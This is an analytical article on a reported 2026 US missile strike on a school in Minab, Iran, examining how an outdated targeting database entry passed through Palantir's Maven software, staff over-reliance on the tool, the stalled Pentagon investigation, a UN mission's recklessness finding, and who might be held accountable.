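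Everything known about AI's role comes from unnamed officials, as do the accounts of an ignored note, missing reviews and bypassed warnings. Some of these officials took part in the Pentagon's investigation, and what they told Bloomberg broadly fits what other sources told CNN. But they said they could share only some of what they knew, and nobody outside the government can check their accounts against the documents.

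### How the school became a first-day target

The error began with the site's classification in the main US targeting database. The school stands on land that used to be part of the military compound, so the classification was probably correct when someone first entered it. It stayed the same after the school was walled off from the compound.

At least one intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Anyone who opened the target's file seven years later would still have read that it was a Revolutionary Guard facility.

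In late February 2026, the Trump administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, and staff fed the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Checking a list of proposed targets against an operation's objectives used to take staff hours. With Maven, they did much of that work for this attack in several minutes, people involved in the review told Bloomberg. Lawyers, imagery specialists and commanders normally examine a target as well, but it is not publicly known how long any of them spent on this one.

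CNN's sources said that databases carried warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to have enough targets ready for the start of the war.

No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site either. Central Command's team of specialists had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian harm programme, and officials had decided to leave such staff out of the planning. Their review had become routine, though it was not compulsory. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were unsure whether a review would have exposed the error, but it would have had a fair chance, because the specialists' job includes mapping a target's civilian surroundings and the school was operating openly.

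US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Having so many targets explains the hurry but does not excuse it, because the United States chose when to start the war. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a target's file with one recent photograph, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. Photographs do not always show what a building is used for, and secrecy may have limited how many analysts could help. Still, such a check would have been feasible here, but not for the crew of the Vincennes, who had only minutes.

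### What Maven did and did not do

People had mistaken the school for a base years earlier, and the Maven software passed on the label they had given the building. Nothing made public shows that Maven made the mistake itself. NATO made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an old map.

Maven may have contributed in two other ways. It let staff process a very long list very quickly, though commanders chose to use that speed on more targets instead of longer checks. It may also have given false reassurance. According to the officials, some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear where they got this idea. If the software had no such function, the absence of an alert was no evidence that the school's file was sound, but they may have taken it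 as such, which would be an error of omission.

A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and that nothing showed a fault in its software. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information in Maven. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

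After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag problems that human reviewers may have missed. The functions have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. Adding them is consistent with the company's position, since a firm can sell a safeguard that it was not previously obliged to provide. But Palantir had them working within months, so the safeguard was technically possible and probably not very hard to build.

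The new functions could also make the original problem worse. Staff already expected warnings without good reason, and the new functions give them a reason. They need to know how many stale files the software misses, but nobody has published that figure. For example, if 40 of 1,000 files were badly out of date and the software flagged 30 of them, the other ten would reach reviewers with no warning, and reviewers might check them less carefully than before.

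### The Pentagon's investigation

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit its intended target.

The third stage is usually a much wider review of imagery and other intelligence by the Defense Intelligence Agency. By early July nobody had ordered it, which CNN's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official said that a separate investigation had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of CNN's sources disagreed.

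The sources also suspected a political motive. In 2025 a third-stage review had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. That would give officials a reason to avoid another such review, but it does not prove that anyone blocked this one for that reason.

The Pentagon gave the separate investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general submitted a report in April, but Central Command held on to it because, the US official said, the failures went back years and needed further examination. That explanation is believable given the age of the database entry. But Central Command also restricted access to the interviews with people involved in the strike to a handful of officers, according to CNN's sources, while other commanders were still choosing targets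 in Iran. Those commanders could have learned in April that staff were trusting Maven to find old intelligence, but as a result of these decisions they may not have heard about it.

In March Trump said Iran was responsible for the strike, then that he would live with whatever the investigation found. On 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he doubted that a conclusive report could exist.

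In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to delay the report until after the elections at the earliest. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site summarising an article in The Atlantic, wrote that the causes of the strike were still not public.

None of these accounts mentions any discipline. Commanders may have reprimanded people privately, as they can after any strike, but they have announced nothing.

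### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, made up of three experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, published its findings on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a US war crime. According to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, partly because survivors said it was hit twice. It found no sign that the school was in military use.

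On the legal duty, The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* quotes the mission as saying that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. This is the firmest part of the finding, because public images and a website were enough to show what the building was, and checking them would have taken almost no effort.

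The mission also held that failing to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", and that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). That wording closely follows the Yugoslavia tribunal's recklessness standard.

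This is harder to accept on the evidence the mission reportedly used. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission pointed to statements in which Trump and Hegseth dismissed practices that protect civilians. Hegseth, for instance, had promised a war without "stupid rules of engagement". Such remarks show an attitude to civilian harm, but not whether anyone thought this building might be a school. The warnings that CNN's sources described would be much stronger evidence if they applied to the Minab file and a commander read them.

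The mission also wrote that "the US" was aware of the risk. A state can know something through the combined knowledge of its staff, but a criminal court would need to find that a particular person was aware of the risk. The crime the mission named, launching an indiscriminate attack, also fits the facts poorly. The term usually describes an attack that is not aimed at a specific military target, whereas these missiles seem to have hit the building that the planners had chosen and believed was military.

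The mission is not a court and cannot bring charges, but prosecutors can use its findings. The United States did not answer the mission's letters. In response to the report, a White House spokeswoman said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Pentagon declined to comment and said its own investigation was continuing.

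Human Rights Watch (2026) had reached a more cautious conclusion in March, when only preliminary findings were known. It argued that the findings showed a violation of the laws of war that could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake", even if nobody had deliberately targeted children. That conclusion doesn't require proof of what any commander was thinking, and later evidence has strengthened it.

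### Congress and the unreleased report

Senators asked Hegseth on 11 March whether the military had used AI tools in the targeting but got no substantive answer, according to Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026). In June some senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). More than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version in July, along with a plan to prevent a repeat. In October over 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote again, complaining that after six months the Pentagon had neither acknowledged responsibility nor released its findings (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026).

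The annual defence bill could turn these requests into a legal duty. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. A fixed date would work better, because the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing and the 30 days do not start until it says otherwise. The House provision also would not require the Pentagon to publish the report. The Senate's draft would compel the release of reports on Minab and other cases of civilian harm.

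The House passed its bill on 22 July, but Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version that month. Negotiators were working on a final measure in mid-October, and no final text appears to have been published by early December. It is therefore uncertain whether either provision will become law.

Hegseth faced an impeachment resolution in November. One of its articles accused him of dismantling the systems that protect civilians and cited the Minab strike, according to *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*, a report in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026) reports that the House voted 211 to 204 on 10 November to send the resolution to committee, which effectively killed it. Hegseth said he stood behind all the operations at issue. Democrats take control of the House in January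 and have promised investigations, so they may be able to demand the report even if the defence bill does not require it.

### Who could answer for the strike

The analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 bears the least blame. To prove dereliction of duty, prosecutors would have to show that the analyst had a duty to correct the main database, or to alert whoever ran it, and neglected it. The exact wording of the note, which is not public, matters because "new wall on the east side" is a much weaker warning than "this is now a school". The analyst may also have been a civilian, whom a court-martial normally cannot try, and military law generally sets a five-year limit on charges such as dereliction. Punishing one of the few people known to have recorded the change would also encourage other analysts to write less.

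Whoever managed the main database has more to explain. A case against that person would need a rule on how often staff had to review each entry, and proof that the person was responsible for applying it and neglected it despite having the means to comply. The entry was out of date for about nine years, so several people probably held the post in turn, and each could blame the others or a lack of staff. An investigator would want the entry's full editing history, any requests for more analysts, and the reasons for keeping the 2019 note in a separate system. Unless someone ignored a specific request to correct the entry, the case seems to support at most a reprimand or removal from the post.

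The fault of the Maven user who moved the site up the list depends mainly on why that person expected a warning. If an instructor had said that Maven would detect old intelligence, the user acted much as the Patriot crews of 2003 did when they followed their training, and the fault would lie mostly with whoever designed or approved the instruction. If orders told the user to check the date of the imagery and the user did not, a charge of dereliction would be possible. The training materials, the orders and a record of the user's screen would settle most of this. The interviews may already contain the answer, but only a few officers can read them.

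The commander who approved the target is the individual most exposed to a serious charge. Suppose a notice on the Minab file warned that its intelligence was badly out of date, and the commander read it and approved the strike to save time. That commander would resemble the reckless captain who heard that a child might be in the car, though "this file is old" is a vaguer warning than "there seems to be a child". Prosecutors could consider involuntary manslaughter. If the notice covered thousands of targets at once, or if a subordinate dismissed it before the list reached the commander, recklessness would be hard to prove, though negligence might not be.

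Prosecutors would need evidence that is missing: the text of the warning, the name of the person who overrode it, and some record of what that person knew about how often old entries were wrong. They would also need to know whether one approval covered both missiles. If someone ordered the second after seeing the effects of the first, that was a separate decision to examine and another chance to stop.

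An international trial is unlikely whatever those records contain. A commander who mistook the school for a base would probably lack the intent that the International Criminal Court requires. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the court, so it could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case. The United States could veto a referral.

Palantir's liability depends first on its contract. If the contract required Maven to detect outdated intelligence and Maven did not, the government could demand repayment or a correction. If the contract contained no such requirement, a claimant would have to show that the company or its staff led users to believe that Maven did this, or knew that users believed it and did not correct them. That is worth investigating because Palantir has employees at Central Command's headquarters who keep the software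 running. The relevant evidence would be sales presentations, training sessions and support messages, none of which is public. American courts generally do not accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from making them. The functions added to Maven after the strike would therefore be of limited help to a claimant.

The people who set the pace of the strikes may have contributed the most and may be the hardest to punish. A general who planned the first day could be charged with dereliction or removed from command if staff had warned that 1,000 targets would leave no time to verify old files and the general went ahead anyway. Investigators would need the planning orders, the staff's estimates of how long verification would take, and any written objections. Hegseth and Trump are civilians, so no court-martial can try them. Congressional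 hearings, impeachment and elections can hold them accountable, but these work badly while the Pentagon withholds the report. It is also hard to prove that the cuts to civilian harm staff contributed to the strike, because nobody can be certain that a full team would have stopped it.

The case against the United States as a state is the strongest and requires the fewest secret documents. It requires proof that US forces fired the missiles and that they broke a rule, such as the duty to do what is feasible to verify a target. The missile type and the public images provide most of that proof. The 2019 note would add to it by showing that one part of the government had information that another part failed to use. The case does not depend on whether the failure lay with Maven, the database or the people using them.

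Finding a court to hear the claim is difficult. In earlier cases against the United States at the International Court of Justice, Iran relied on a 1955 friendship treaty, which ended after the United States withdrew. The United States could still pay compensation voluntarily, as it offered to do for Flight 655. It acknowledged shooting down that airliner on the same day, but more than six months after the Minab strike it had not publicly accepted responsibility.

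### The records an investigator needs

*Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult*, a 2023 Just Security article, points out that the law of armed conflict requires states to act on serious violations but does not specify what evidence they must collect. Five kinds of record would be particularly useful in the Minab case.

| Record | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
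| Inputs | Which database entry, images and warnings reached Maven, and how old they were | Why nobody had corrected the entry |
| Software version and settings | Whether Maven had any check for old intelligence at the time | Whether users knew |
| Output | How highly Maven ranked the site, and whether it produced an alert | Why the site got that rank |
| What the user saw | Whether the date of the imagery was on the screen or several clicks away | Whether the user noticed it |
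| Time spent | How long each reviewer had the file open | Whether the reviewer was reading it, or had studied it elsewhere |

The last two are easy to neglect because engineers usually keep logs to repair software, not to judge its users. A log entry such as "target approved, 09:14" does not show whether the officer compared three photographs or clicked through a list. It would help to know if the officer had approved 60 targets in the previous half-hour, an average of 30 seconds each.

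Even complete records may not show why the software made a recommendation, a difficulty often called the "black box" problem. Rerunning the software with altered inputs helps less with some generative models, which can answer the same question differently each time. Reruns then show only the range of likely answers, and the original output is lost unless someone saved it.

At Minab, though, the AI's opacity may matter less than people fear. The file listed the building as belonging to the Guard's navy, which commanders wanted to strike, so a junior officer working without AI would also have put it on the target list. Software logs can only partly explain why so many people accepted the file. Investigators also have to ask the people involved what they believed and who had told them so.

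Just Security also notes that investigators have to decide whether an incident came from malice, a technical fault or a systemic problem, and that states have often faced criticism for calling incidents accidents too readily. This decision affects which records are kept. The House defence bill would create a Pentagon programme to report and analyse AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. If officials agreed with Palantir that Maven had worked properly, they might never enter the Minab strike in it. The programme would be more useful if it also covered cases in which the software worked as its makers intended but people expected it to do something else.

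Engineers could help settle how much Maven contributed by loading the February version with the Minab file as it was at the time, then adding the 2019 note and a recent photograph to see whether the site's rank fell or a warning appeared. If nothing changed, connecting the two systems would not have been enough to save the school, and someone would still have had to read the note. Palantir has altered Maven since the strike, so the test requires a saved copy of the version Central Command was using that day.
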